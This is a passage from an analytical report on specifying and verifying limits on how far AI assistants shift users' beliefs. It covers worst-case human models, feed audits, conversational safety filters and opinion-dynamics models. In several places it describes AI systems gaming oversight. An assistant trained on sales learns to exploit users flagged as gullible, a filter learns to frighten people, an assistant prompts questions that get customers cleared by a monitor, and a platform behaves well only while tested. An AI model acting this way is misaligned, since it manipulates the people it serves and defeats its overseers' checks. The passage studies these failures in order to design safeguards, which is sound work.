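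This delay is hard to avoid when the evidence of vulnerability comes from the conversation itself. In the test where both kinds of user began with identical messages, Williams and colleagues' model also had to talk to people before it could tell them apart, and it still made many mistakes. A customer who was secure when they opened the account may also lose a partner or a job a year later.

The provider could ask customers to declare themselves vulnerable, but those most at risk may be the least likely to do so. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT avrà un contatto di fiducia per le crisi psicologiche* raises this objection to an OpenAI feature that lets adults name a trusted person to be notified if they seem to need support. Many people confide in a chatbot because they don't want anyone else to know, so they have little reason to turn the feature on.

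If customers don't declare that they are vulnerable, the provider has to infer grief, debt or mental illness from what they write and how they behave. Sharma and colleagues had language models grade individual conversations, but needed only the totals to estimate how common vulnerability is. To protect a particular customer, the provider has to link the judgement to that customer's account. It may end up storing sensitive guesses, many of them wrong, about people who never agreed to it.

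Those guesses would also help anyone who wanted to exploit the customers. If the assistant can see a vulnerability score and its training rewards sales, the score can show it whom to exploit, as the word "gullible" did in the simulated users' notes. Williams and colleagues did find that the model learned to exploit users slightly more slowly when the notes called them gullible, perhaps because its safety training made it more careful with such people. But the test with favourite colours suggests that this caution can't be relied on, since a harmless-looking detail that correlates with vulnerability works just as well as an explicit label.

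A safer design would keep the score in a separate system that can only switch a customer to the neutral page, and would exclude flagged customers' feedback from training. This limits misuse of the score, but the assistant could still learn to recognise the customers the detector misses. Alternatively, the provider could collect no such information and treat every customer as one of the most easily swayed, which would make the service worse for everyone else.

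## Worst-case human models and what they cost

A provider that treats every customer as one of the most easily swayed is giving a simple kind of robust guarantee. The verifier replaces the single human model with a set $\mathcal{K}$ and requires the specification to hold under every model in the set:

$$\max_{K\in\mathcal{K}}\;\Pr_{\pi,K}\left[\,D(h_T,b_T)>\varepsilon\,\right]\le\delta \quad\text{for every user in the class } C.$$

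Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people by nondeterminism. Formally, this means bounding the probability of a violation under the least favourable human model in a set. If that probability is at most $\delta$, it is at most $\delta$ under every other model in the set.

The formula assumes that one model describes a user for the whole conversation. A more cautious verifier lets the model change at every exchange. Suppose that under one model a user moves by 0.04 after the first message and not at all after the second, and that under another model the reverse happens. A user who follows either model throughout moves by 0.04, which is within the assistant's limit of 0.05, but a user who switches from the first model to the second between messages moves by 0.08, which exceeds it.

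### What the set costs

Suppose $\mathcal{K}$ allows each message to raise the chance of choosing fund A by up to $a$. Ten messages could then raise it by up to $10a$. Even if $a$ is only 0.01, that total is 0.10, and the verifier has to stop the conversation after five messages, when the total could reach 0.05. A smaller $a$ allows longer conversations but is harder to justify. The last column of the table gives the number of readers a trial needs to detect a shift of size $a$ from a known baseline of 0.50, by the usual statistical standards.

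| Largest shift per message | Messages within the limit of 0.05 | Readers needed to detect such a shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | About 20 |
| 0.01 | 5 | About 20,000 |
| 0.001 | 50 | About 2 million |

Even then, the trial would cover only one message.

The most extreme model in a set determines how much the set restricts what an AI can say. Adding a thousand models of people who barely react restricts nothing further, but adding one model of a user who can move by 0.30 can rule out useful messages. If this user treats any stated advantage of a fund as a recommendation, the message "Fund A charges 0.2% a year and fund B charges 0.9%" breaks the limit, even if it is true and is what most customers need to know. If the rule limits movement towards either fund, every informative message fails.

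The provider can drop this type of user from $\mathcal{K}$. The proof then works, but it doesn't cover real customers of that type. If they make up a share $\rho$ of all customers, the probability of a violation for a randomly chosen customer is at most $\delta+\rho$. With $\delta$ at 0.01 and $\rho$ at 0.05, the bound is 0.06, and most of it comes from $\rho$, which has to be estimated outside the proof.

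### Auditing for the most gullible user

An auditor would not have to search a whole set of models if one hypothetical user reacted at least as strongly as everyone else. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, use this idea to audit the algorithms that choose what people see. Their early version compares a user's feed with a "natural" reference feed, based on what the user has agreed to see, for example by following an account. The version presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 instead compares an algorithm's feeds for two inputs, such as a left-leaning user and a right-leaning user who should get similar medical advice. An auditor can still use one of the inputs as a fixed baseline.

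The audit has four steps:

1. The auditor chooses two inputs, which can describe hypothetical users.
2. The platform's algorithm produces a feed of $n$ items for each. The auditor doesn't need to see how the algorithm works.
3. From each feed, the auditor estimates the parameters $\theta$ of a random process that could have produced it. The estimate comes from the minimum-variance unbiased estimator, which is right on average and varies less from sample to sample than any other estimator with that property.
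4. The auditor reports a violation if the two estimates, $\hat\theta$ and $\hat\theta'$, are too far apart:

$$(\hat\theta-\hat\theta')^{\top}\,I(\hat\theta)\,(\hat\theta-\hat\theta')\;\ge\;\frac{2}{n}\,\chi^2_r(1-\alpha).$$

Here $I$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much information each item provides about $\theta$. The threshold uses the chi-squared distribution for $r$ parameters, and $\alpha$ is the acceptable false-alarm rate.

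Suppose the savings app has a news feed, and $\theta$ is the share of its items that favour fund A. With 100 items per feed, a share near one half and $\alpha$ at 5%, the auditor reports a violation once the two shares differ by about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 items, a difference of 4.4 points is enough.

The estimator represents what Cen and Shah call the "most gullible user", who pays close attention to every word. They reason that anyone who learns differently from the feed is either biased, like someone who stays in favour of vaccines whatever they read, or less certain in their conclusions. Their proof assumes that users treat a choice between two options as a statistical test of which is better, that the value of each option is a linear function of $\theta$ plus a constant, and that there is a test that is best in every case. It doesn't assume that people follow Bayes' rule.

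However, a biased user can also be more gullible than the estimator. Someone who sees a feed in which 55% of items favour fund A and concludes that the true share is 60% has moved twice as far from 50% as the "most gullible user" would. Such users are plausible, since Augenblick and colleagues found overreaction of about this size to very weak evidence.

Another argument in the proof does cover them. A user's decision can't reveal more about which input produced the feed than the feed itself does, so if nobody can tell the two feeds apart, nobody can tell the resulting decisions apart, however strangely the user reasons.

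Passing the audit doesn't show that the feeds are that similar. The theorem limits false alarms as the number of items grows without bound. For a single parameter, no unbiased test misses fewer violations, but this one may still miss many. Suppose one feed draws each of its 100 items from a process that favours fund A half the time, and the other from a process that favours it 60% of the time. The audit misses this difference in about 70% of cases. A user who picks A when more than 55 items favour it would pick it 14% of the time with the first feed and 82% of the time with the second. This shift of 0.68 is more than 13 times the limit for the savings assistant. With 1,000 items from each process, the audit would detect the difference more than 99% of the time. Cen and Shah report no experiments, so it isn't known how the audit performs on a real platform.

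They do show that the platform can comply without losing anything under certain conditions, because it can often pass by making its feeds more varied. Each item then reveals less about $\theta$, so a larger gap between the two feeds stays below the threshold.

Huleihel and Refael (2022), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, prefer to average a platform's influence across many users rather than use the most gullible user as the worst case. They object that this user may be unrealistically gullible, which would cause too many false alarms, and that people could create fake accounts that are even more gullible. The second objection doesn't fit well with their statement that the gullible user comes from the model and not from data, because fake accounts then can't affect it. They also object that the worst-case approach prevents people from gradually changing their opinions,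 but the audit compares two feeds, so it allows any change that both would cause.

Huleihel and Refael's criticism of the statistics is stronger. Cen and Shah assume that the items are independent draws from a process that doesn't change, so a platform could behave well while being tested and badly afterwards. Huleihel and Refael instead model how each item depends on the previous one and monitor the platform over time. But their average can hide a large effect on a small group, which the worst case was meant to prevent.

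### How robots predict people

Engineers who build robots to work near people face the same trade-off. The most cautious method computes a reachable set, which contains every place a person could be after a given time. Someone who can run at 13 metres per second could be anywhere within 13 metres after one second. A robot that needs a second to stop would have to stay at least 13 metres from everyone, so it could never use a corridor. If its designers assume that people walk at no more than 1.5 metres per second, the distance falls to 1.5 metres, but the guarantee no longer covers anyone who runs.

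Such assumptions are part of what engineers call the operational design domain, the conditions under which a system should be safe. For aircraft collision avoidance, these conditions include limits on each aircraft's thrust. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) say in *Human-AI Safety* that without good human models, the safest choice has been to rigidly assume the worst, which often makes machines overcautious even in ordinary encounters.

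A robot can instead predict where a person is probably going. If people usually walk straight to the door, the robot can pass behind them. But if somebody steps around a puddle that the robot hasn't detected, the prediction is wrong and the robot still assigns it a high probability.

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) have the robot also estimate how well its model is working. They assume that a person at position $x$ makes move $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(x,u)}$, where $Q$ measures how well the move serves the person's supposed goal. The earlier formula for a saver's choice has the same form, and $\beta$ again describes how consistently the person chooses. When $\beta$ is zero, all moves are equally likely. The robot updates its estimate of $\beta$ by Bayes' rule after every move.

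Suppose a person can only walk straight on or swerve. They swerve 10% of the time under the high value of $\beta$ and 50% of the time under the low value. The robot starts with a probability of 0.9 on the high value, so it expects a swerve with probability 0.14. After seeing two swerves, it puts a probability of about 0.74 on the low value and expects another swerve with probability 0.39. The person's unexpected behavior has widened the robot's prediction, so it now leaves more room. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) is about making predictions of this kind faster.

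The method gives up the worst-case guarantee. Even its widest prediction assumes people move at random, so it doesn't cover someone who deliberately walks into the robot's path. The method also needs time to detect that the model is failing, and the distance between robot and person provides that time.

### Safety filters for conversations

Bajcsy and Fisac propose extending these methods to conversations between people and AI systems. They define safety as always meeting a person's critical needs, such as not being injured or financially ruined. In their example, a child asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. Telling the child to get a bowl does no harm by itself, but a few steps later the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. The chatbot can prevent this by specifying a microwave-safe bowl at the start.

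To find such replies, they describe the conversation as a game between the AI and an imaginary opponent who chooses the person's reactions. The opponent may choose any reaction within a stated bound and tries to cause a failure. Let $z_t$ be the AI's internal record of the situation at time $t$, and let $\ell(z_t)$ be the remaining margin before a failure. The value of the game is

$$V(z_0)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\text{allowed reactions}}\;\min_{t\ge0}\;\ell(z_t).$$

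If $V$ is zero or more, the AI can avoid failure however the person reacts within the bound. Always playing this game would make the AI safe but not very useful, so Bajcsy and Fisac use the game to filter the AI's replies. A monitor checks each proposed reply and lets it through if a cautious fallback policy could still prevent failure afterward. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

For the savings assistant, the margin is 0.05 minus the largest rise that could have occurred so far. Suppose the fallback is the neutral page. Unlike a stopped car, a user's opinion may keep moving after the switch, here by another 0.01, as the user thinks about the conversation. If the largest possible rise so far is 0.02, a draft that could add 0.02 just passes. A draft that could add 0.025 fails because, although the total of 0.045 is under the limit, the further movement after the switch could take it to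 0.055.

Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a filter of this kind keeps the AI out of failure whatever replies it proposes, provided that the conversation starts from a state the monitor rates as safe, the monitor accurately predicts whether the fallback will work, and the person stays within the bound. "Failure" means a state in which the AI judges that something may have gone wrong, and they acknowledge that a chatbot may not notice that it has hurt someone psychologically. They also expect filters built from learned components to offer only statistical assurances, which leave room for rare disasters. The proof shows how to use a bound on people's reactions, but the bound itself has to come from elsewhere.

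### A working filter without the worst case

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), including Bajcsy and Fisac, built a filter called ReGuard based on these ideas. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to predict whether a proposed action would lead to failure and to suggest a safer one. They tested it only in simulation.

| Task | ReGuard's success rate | Comparison |
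|---|---|---|
| Steering a car past obstacles | 77.3% | 85.2% for a filter that could see the true state of the simulation |
| Keeping a shopping cart under $50 | 87.5% (7 of 8 carts) | 87.5% for GPT-4o without special training |
| Advising a driver who follows advice only if it seems urgent | 53.3% | 42.9% for the same small model before the training |

In the steering task, the monitor correctly identified 99% of the actions from which ReGuard could recover, but only 56% of those from which it couldn't. The monitor therefore overestimated how often its fallback could recover, which is the dangerous kind of error for a safety filter.

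These results provide little evidence about worst-case human models. The formula behind ReGuard has no opponent who chooses the person's reactions. In the third task, the driver was another language model, and ReGuard received the correct steering action, so it only had to put that action into words. Pandya and colleagues also note that their method needs a simulator that reliably shows which outcomes are safe. For a rule against manipulation, that simulator would have to include an accurate human model.

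The example of the driver who ignored calm advice also shows how a filter can itself become manipulative. ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put the recommended action in capital letters. That is reasonable when a crash is imminent, but the training rewarded ReGuard for avoiding crashes, so it would have favoured any wording that prevented them. If a savings provider defined failure only as financial loss, its filter might learn to frighten customers away from risky funds. The definition of failure has to include improper influence, which again requires deciding which changes count.

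*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) uses no human model. It applies reachability analysis to a language model's text generation to predict whether an unfinished reply will become harmful. A classifier trained on safety data labels what is harmful, so the method checks outputs but doesn't limit their effects on a reader.

### What could replace a top speed

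The limit on how fast a person can run is useful because it comes from the human body and holds whatever the robot does. It also limits how far a person can move in a given time, so a robot that is far enough away can react before a collision. Beliefs have no known limit of this kind, as the earlier example of a bankruptcy showed. Reading speed limits how many words reach a person per minute, but not how much each word affects their beliefs.

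One bound holds for every possible reader and so needs no human model. Suppose the assistant gives each user exactly the neutral page with probability 0.95 and writes freely the rest of the time. At least 95% of the time, users see the neutral page they would have seen anyway, so nobody's chance of choosing fund A can rise by more than 0.05. The part of Cen and Shah's proof that covers all users relies on the same reasoning. But most users would get no benefit from the assistant, and the bound weakens with repeated use. Over 20 conversations, a user would have a 64% chance of receiving at least one freely written text.

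The provider could also limit what people can do instead of how much their beliefs change. If customers can move at most 5% of their savings between funds each month, a persuasive conversation can't make them lose all their savings overnight. Pandya and colleagues' shopping task is similar, because the filter can measure how far the cart is below the budget without knowing what the shopper believes. A limit on transfers gives customers time to reconsider and the provider time to notice a problem. But it also delays customers with good reasons to move their money, and it doesn't stop the assistant from changing anyone's mind.

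An assistant that searches for effective messages is likely to exceed the largest shift measured in experiments so far, so a provider would have poor grounds for using that shift as the limit. A better estimate of the maximum would require experimenters to try as hard as they could to manipulate people, including vulnerable ones.

### Can monitoring shrink the set?

A provider could start with a wide set of human models and remove those that don't fit the user. This rarely works with a purely worst-case set, because almost any user might type almost anything, so hardly any reply rules out a model. To narrow the set further, the monitor needs probabilities, which make the guarantee statistical.

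Suppose 50 of the provider's 1,000 customers are the trusting type who can move by 0.30, and the other 950 are steady. After each message, a steady customer asks a critical question with probability 0.6 and a trusting one with probability 0.2. The monitor gives customers the full service if they ask a critical question after each of the first three messages. On average, it clears about 205 steady customers and 0.4 trusting ones, so only 0.2% of those cleared are at risk. The other 745 steady customers stay on the restricted service.

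If trusting customers actually ask critical questions half the time, the monitor clears about six of them, and 3% of the cleared group is at risk. The safety of the smaller set therefore depends on a human model of how each type replies. Optimisation can also make this model fail, because an assistant that earns more reward with cleared customers could learn to prompt the questions that get them cleared, for example by ending each message with "Do you have any doubts about the fees?"

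Asking customers directly which fund they would choose gives better evidence than guessing from their questions, but one answer isn't enough to tell whether a customer's chance of choosing a fund is 0.50 or 0.55. Asking repeatedly may also influence the choice.

Monitoring is safer when it can only widen the set of human models. The provider can begin with the smallest set it can defend and switch to a larger one when a user reacts in a way that was unlikely under those models, as the robot does when a person swerves. A false alarm then deprives the user of some useful advice but doesn't expose them to more influence. The provider also needs a safety margin, like the robot's distance from the person, because the surprising reaction may already be the harm. It could plan for a shift of at most 0.02 and keep the remaining 0.03 in reserve. That reserve is enough only if no single message can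 use it up before the monitor responds, so the provider still needs a limit on how far one message can move a person.

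## Opinion dynamics and the cumulative effects of many interactions

Suppose the provider finds such a limit, and one conversation with the savings assistant can raise a customer's chance of choosing fund A by at most 0.005, a tenth of what the rule allows. The average chance across all customers can still rise by much more than 0.05, because customers come back for more conversations and in between talk to friends, including some who have never used the assistant.

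The customers also all use the same assistant. If 1,000 separate advisers each moved one customer by 0.005 in a random direction, the shifts would nearly cancel, and the average would typically change by about 0.0002. If one assistant moves all 1,000 customers in the same direction, the average changes by the full 0.005, and the assistant can do this again in the next round.

Models of opinion dynamics describe how people's opinions change as they hear one another's. In the models below, $x_i(k)$ is person $i$'s opinion after $k$ rounds. For a saver, this is the chance of choosing fund A. The human state $h$ is reduced to this one number, but the human model $K$ must now include other people's opinions. The AI is another participant, with a fixed opinion.

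### Averaging

In the model named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of the opinions they hear, including their own:

$$x_i(k+1)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(k), \qquad \sum_j w_{ij}=1.$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is the influence of person $j$ on person $i$. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) sets out what mathematicians have proved about this model. Opinions never leave their initial range. If everyone gives some weight to their own opinion, opinions settle, and everyone settles on the same one if at least one person influences everyone else, directly or through other people. If that person's opinion never changes, everyone else therefore comes to share it, unless another person's opinion is also fixed.

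Suppose the savers start at 0.50 and the AI always favours fund A, so its position is 1. Everyone gives the AI a weight of $w = 0.01$, so the gap between the savers and the AI shrinks by 1% per round. The first round moves the savers by 0.005, which is within the limit for a conversation. By the eleventh round the total shift has passed 0.05, and after 69 rounds half the gap has closed, because $0.99^{69}\approx 0.50$. With further rounds, the savers' positions approach 1, where everyone is certain to choose fund A.

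The theorem gives the same final result if only one of 1,000 savers listens to the AI and the rest listen to each other. But if everyone mixes evenly, closing half the gap takes about 69,000 rounds, or more than 1,300 years at one round a week. A specification for a population therefore needs a time limit as well as a limit on the shift in opinion.

### Attachment to initial views

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added people's attachment to the views they started with:

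$$x_i(k+1)=\lambda_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(k)+(1-\lambda_i)\,x_i(0).$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the person's susceptibility to influence. At $\lambda_i = 1$ for everyone, this is DeGroot's model again. If everyone has a susceptibility below 1, opinions always settle at

$$x(\infty)=(I-\Lambda W)^{-1}(I-\Lambda)\,x(0),$$

where $W$ contains the weights, $\Lambda$ has the susceptibilities on its diagonal and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each final opinion is a weighted average of the initial ones, and people usually go on disagreeing.

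Suppose each saver keeps a weight of $s = 0.09$ on their initial view, gives 0.01 to the AI and spreads the remaining 0.90 evenly over what everyone thinks now. With $a$ for the AI's position, the mean opinion $m$ changes as follows:

$$m(k+1)=(1-w-s)\,m(k)+s\,m(0)+w\,a.$$

The mean opinion stops changing once it has moved a fraction $w/(w+s)$ of the way to the AI's opinion. Here that fraction is 10%, so the mean goes from 0.50 to 0.55 and the assistant just meets the limit. The table shows how strongly this result depends on $s$.

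| Weight on initial view, $s$ | Mean after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 69 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DeGroot) | 0.505 | 0.548 | 0.750 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.546 | 0.688 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.597 | 0.60 |
| 0.09 | 0.505 | 0.533 | 0.550 | 0.55 |

A trial of one conversation can't distinguish these populations, because they all move by 0.005. Even after ten rounds, the first and last rows differ by only 0.015. Detecting that difference from people's choices would take more than 8,000 participants if they chose independently, and even more if they influenced one another.

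The attachment may also fade. If savers adopt their current view as a new starting point once a year, the AI closes about 10% of the remaining gap each year, and more than half of the original gap in seven years. In a ten-week study, these savers would seem firmly anchored.

### Bounded confidence

Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause assume that people listen only to those who already roughly agree with them. Each person takes the plain average of all opinions within a distance $d$ of their own:

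$$x_i(k+1)=\frac{1}{|I_i(k)|}\sum_{j\in I_i(k)}x_j(k), \qquad I_i(k)=\{\,j:|x_j(k)-x_i(k)|\le d\,\}.$$

According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018), opinions among $n$ people in this model always stop changing after at most on the order of $n^3$ rounds. Any two people then either agree exactly or differ by more than $d$. Once a gap wider than $d$ opens between neighbouring opinions, it never closes.

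The AI's most extreme position may now be its least effective. Suppose 99 savers all start at 0.50, with $d$ at 0.2. An AI at 1.0 is too far away to influence them. An AI at 0.60 again has a weight of 0.01, as one voice in 100, and gradually draws everyone to 0.60. An AI that can move and always stays 0.2 ahead of the savers shifts them by 0.002 per round, so they reach 0.80 after 150 rounds. A verifier that tested only the extreme position would miss this influence.

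The verifier also cannot test only the largest and smallest plausible $d$, because making people slightly more open-minded can leave the population more divided. In the tutorial's simulations with 100 people, opinions ended in seven clusters at $d = 0.05$ and eight at 0.06, and in three clusters at 0.11 and four at 0.12.

### Writing and proving a limit for a population

A collective specification limits what happens to a whole population. Its baseline is the same population without the AI, in which people still talk to one another. In the table, $x_T$ is everyone's opinions after $T$ rounds with the AI, and $b_T$ is their opinions without it. $P$ is the share of people with opinions below 0.2 or above 0.8, and $\kappa$ is a tolerance that someone has to choose.

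| Limit on | Requirement | A change it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the mean | $\lvert\bar x_T-\bar b_T\rvert\le\varepsilon$ | Half the people move up and half move down |
| Lost diversity | $\mathrm{Var}(b_T)-\mathrm{Var}(x_T)\le\kappa$ | Everyone moves the same distance |
| Polarisation | $P(x_T)-P(b_T)\le\kappa$ | Everyone gathers at 0.75 |

If the model includes chance, each requirement must hold with probability at least $1-\delta$.

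The choice of model can turn a limit into one that every AI meets. In DeGroot's model, a well-connected population eventually reaches full agreement even without the AI, so no AI can reduce the long-run diversity of opinion and a limit on lost diversity rules nothing out. Real populations keep disagreeing, which is one reason to prefer a model in which people stay attached to their initial opinions.

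Control theory offers a way to prove a limit on the mean for any number of rounds. The verifier looks for an invariant set, a range that the mean cannot leave once it is inside. Suppose the mean started at 0.50 and is now at most 0.05 higher. The AI can pull it up hardest by taking position 1. After the next round, the shift is at most

$$(1-w-s)\times0.05+w\times0.5.$$

This is no more than 0.05 if $s \ge 9w$. By symmetry, the same holds for downward shifts, so if $s \ge 9w$ in every round, the mean always stays between 0.45 and 0.55.

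The proof doesn't require a theory of why messages persuade people, and it covers an AI that changes its position every round. It assumes that the savers all have equal influence, since otherwise the verifier has to track individual opinions instead of the mean. Its result depends entirely on the ratio of $s$ to $w$. If savers come to trust the AI twice as much, so that $w$ is 0.02, the mean can reach 0.59.

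Attachment also determines whether the provider can repair a violation. If the provider withdraws the AI and savers give its weight to one another, half of the shift disappears in about seven rounds when $s$ is 0.09. In DeGroot's model people have no such attachment, so the shift is permanent.

### The loop between a recommender and its user

So far the AI's position has not depended on what people do, but a recommender's position depends on their clicks. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model one reader and one news service. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and every article takes one side, −1 or 1. The reader updates as in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, with weight $s$ on the initial view and $w$ on the latest article. The reader is more likely to click on articles they agree with, but each headline influences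 them whether they click or not. The service usually shows the side with the higher click rate so far, and shows the other side with probability $\epsilon$.

In one of their examples, $s$ and $w$ are both 0.15, $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and the reader starts at 0.30. If the positive side takes the lead and keeps it, the reader's opinion settles on average at

$$\frac{s\,x(0)+w\,(1-2\epsilon)}{s+w}=\frac{0.045+0.135}{0.30}=0.60.$$

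If the negative side keeps the lead, the average is −0.30. So the same reader using the same service can end up on either side, depending on a few early clicks. With an even random mix of articles, the average would be 0.15, so the service moves the reader by 0.45 in one direction or the other. This distortion equals $\frac{w}{w+s}(1-2\epsilon)$, which contains the same fraction as the savings example.

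A provider can reduce the distortion by adding randomness, but this also lowers the click rate. Raising $\epsilon$ to 0.25 cuts the distortion from 0.45 to 0.25. It also cuts the reader's click rate from 77% to 60% if the positive side leads. Rossi and colleagues find that distortion and click rate are linked in general, because a reader with a more extreme opinion clicks more reliably on articles from one side. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) notes that their framework was one of the first to model this loop, and that it covers just one user and a simple recommender.

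### When a population looks unchanged

Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, extend the model to a large population whose members don't talk to each other. They show that individuals' opinions may change a great deal even when a survey of the population detects no change.

In the simplest case, the recommender gives each user one random recommendation and repeats it forever. Suppose users' initial opinions and the recommendations follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and users end up 90% of the way to what they are shown. The mean opinion stays the same, and the spread of opinions shrinks by only 9%. But a typical user has moved by about $1.27\sigma$, more than the original spread. As users' attachment to their initial views approaches zero, the final distribution of opinions approaches the initial one, while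 the typical shift grows to $1.41\sigma$.

In their simulations with weakly attached users, the settings that shifted individual opinions most tended to change the overall distribution of opinions least. This pattern weakened as users' attachment increased.

Lanzetti and colleagues measure population change by the Wasserstein distance. In its simplest form, this is the smallest average distance that people's opinions would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A provider could use it as a collective specification and check it with anonymous surveys. But it can understate how far people's opinions actually moved, because it is the smallest movement that would produce the change. It cannot exceed the actual average movement, so if every person's total shift from their baseline stays within 0.05, the Wasserstein distance does too. That total has to include the influence people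 pass on to each other, which a limit on single conversations leaves out.

### Testing the models on people

Friedkin and Johnsen's model has the best experimental record of the three. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) reports Friedkin and Francesco Bullo's claim that it is the only such model supported by a consistent series of experiments on people. Friedkin co-developed the model, so he is not a neutral judge, but the experiments are informative.

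*Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) describes a series of experiments with 30 groups of four people and 15 issues. On each issue, participants stated how confident they would need to be to choose a risky option with a high payoff over a safer one with a low payoff. They then distributed chips to show how much weight they had given themselves and each other group member.

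Results from small discussion groups support the idea that people average their own opinions with those of others. *Scale-free interpersonal influences on opinions in complex systems* (2014) reports on 50 groups of four that each discussed five issues. Of the 1,000 final opinions, one lay outside the range of the group's initial opinions. In 32 groups of three, one of 288 did. However, all three models predict that final opinions will stay within the initial range, so this finding doesn't help a verifier choose between them.

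*Gossips and Prejudices* (2013) reproduces the weights from a single group of four people, which show how influence accumulates. The second member gave the third a direct weight of 0.344, but the third, who never moved, supplied about 55% of the second member's final opinion because the other two were listening to the third as well. The three members who did move kept weights of 0.215 to 0.286 on their initial views. If savers were like them, an AI with a weight of 0.01 would move the mean only about 4% of the way toward its own position. However, these figures come from one short discussion and are weak evidence of how long people stay attached to a view about pensions.

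The weights may also change. In *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016) studied groups that discussed a series of issues. They found that the pattern of influence changed from issue to issue, consistent with their theory that people adjust their self-confidence to the influence they have had. An assistant that turns out to be right about fees might likewise get a larger $w$ when it talks about risk.

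In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) compared DeGroot's model with Bayesian updating in experiments with 665 people in Indian villages and 350 university students in Mexico. Participants tried to work out a fact from unreliable signals and their neighbours' guesses. The researchers estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesians, assuming that everyone else was a DeGroot learner, who goes along with the majority of their neighbours' previous guesses.

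The difference matters for cumulative influence because a Bayesian who knows that the AI always takes the same position learns nothing from hearing it a second time, while a DeGroot learner moves towards it in every round. According to an earlier working paper on the village experiment, DeGroot learners often count the same information twice. A provider that measured $w$ among the students could therefore badly underestimate the long-run effect on the villagers.

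The experiment in *Is there negative social influence?* (2014) does not fit bounded confidence well. The more people had disagreed with a source, the further they moved towards it, and a straight line described the relationship best. Under bounded confidence, the movement would drop to zero once the disagreement exceeded $d$. If the experimental result also holds when the source is an AI system, extreme positions are not as harmless as the Hegselmann–Krause model implies.

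None of the three models includes confidence, though it seems to matter. In experiments with general-knowledge questions and a model based on them, *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013) found that a group's opinion moves towards either one very confident person or a cluster of unsure people who happen to agree. In an online game, *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (2022) found that people became more confident when they saw their partner change their mind. A chatbot that gives in to a user could therefore make the user more confident in their opinion without offering any argument for it.

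Fitting the models to opinions on real platforms is harder than fitting them to a game. A network of 1,000 users has up to a million weights, and each round adds only 1,000 new opinions. Researchers can make the problem manageable by assuming that each person listens to only a few others, as in *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks*. Even then, posts may not match private beliefs, and two users may come to agree because they read the same news rather than because one influenced the other. An AI with a fixed position is especially hard to detect this way because it influences everybody at once, so its effect looks like any other general trend.

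### When the AI learns from the people it influences

Language models also learn from their users, so their position can drift along with the population's. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of $N-1$ people and one AI who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person makes their own noisy measurements and also hears the AI's view, which combines everyone's beliefs. They treat that view as independent evidence, although it contains their own opinion from the round before. If the AI gives each person's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$ and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$, the group settles on a false answer with certainty when

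$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1.$$

Below this threshold, the double-counted evidence fades and the group finds the truth, but above it, early errors grow faster than new measurements can correct them. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 in both directions are enough to cross the threshold.

For a million people, the threshold would be only 0.001. But the result assumes that trust doesn't shrink as the group grows, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people do discount large groups. The result also depends on how the AI weights its users. If its training averages over them, each gets a weight of $1/(N-1)$, the left-hand side reduces to $\lambda_2$, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

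Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each copy played a person with an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, and another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's opinions and reported back to them. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, they started balanced around 0.5 and were near 0.9 after 200 rounds. Under DeGroot's model, the mean would have stayed at 0.5 if the authority had reported a plain average. The drift may therefore come from a leaning that the copies share because they are the same model, and that a population of real people would not share.

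Experiments on shared AI writing aids test one direction of the loop with real people. Qiu and colleagues cite work in which writing with an AI influenced people's opinions, and other work in which a group's ideas became more alike. A shared writing aid is much like the fixed AI in the savings example, since it nudges every writer the same way. Experimenters would have to bring the writers back for many sessions to predict its cumulative effect, because they can measure $w$ but not $s$ in a single session.

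Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from ordinary use in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured their diversity, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as expected under the hypothesis if new versions have learned from recent users.

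When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed towards a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not. They call the evidence preliminary because something else may have changed on those dates. A new version of the chatbot may, for example, be better at certain tasks and attract more requests for them. The measure also covers what people write about, and people who all ask a chatbot about the same election may still disagree about who should win.

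## Limiting what a system can say or select

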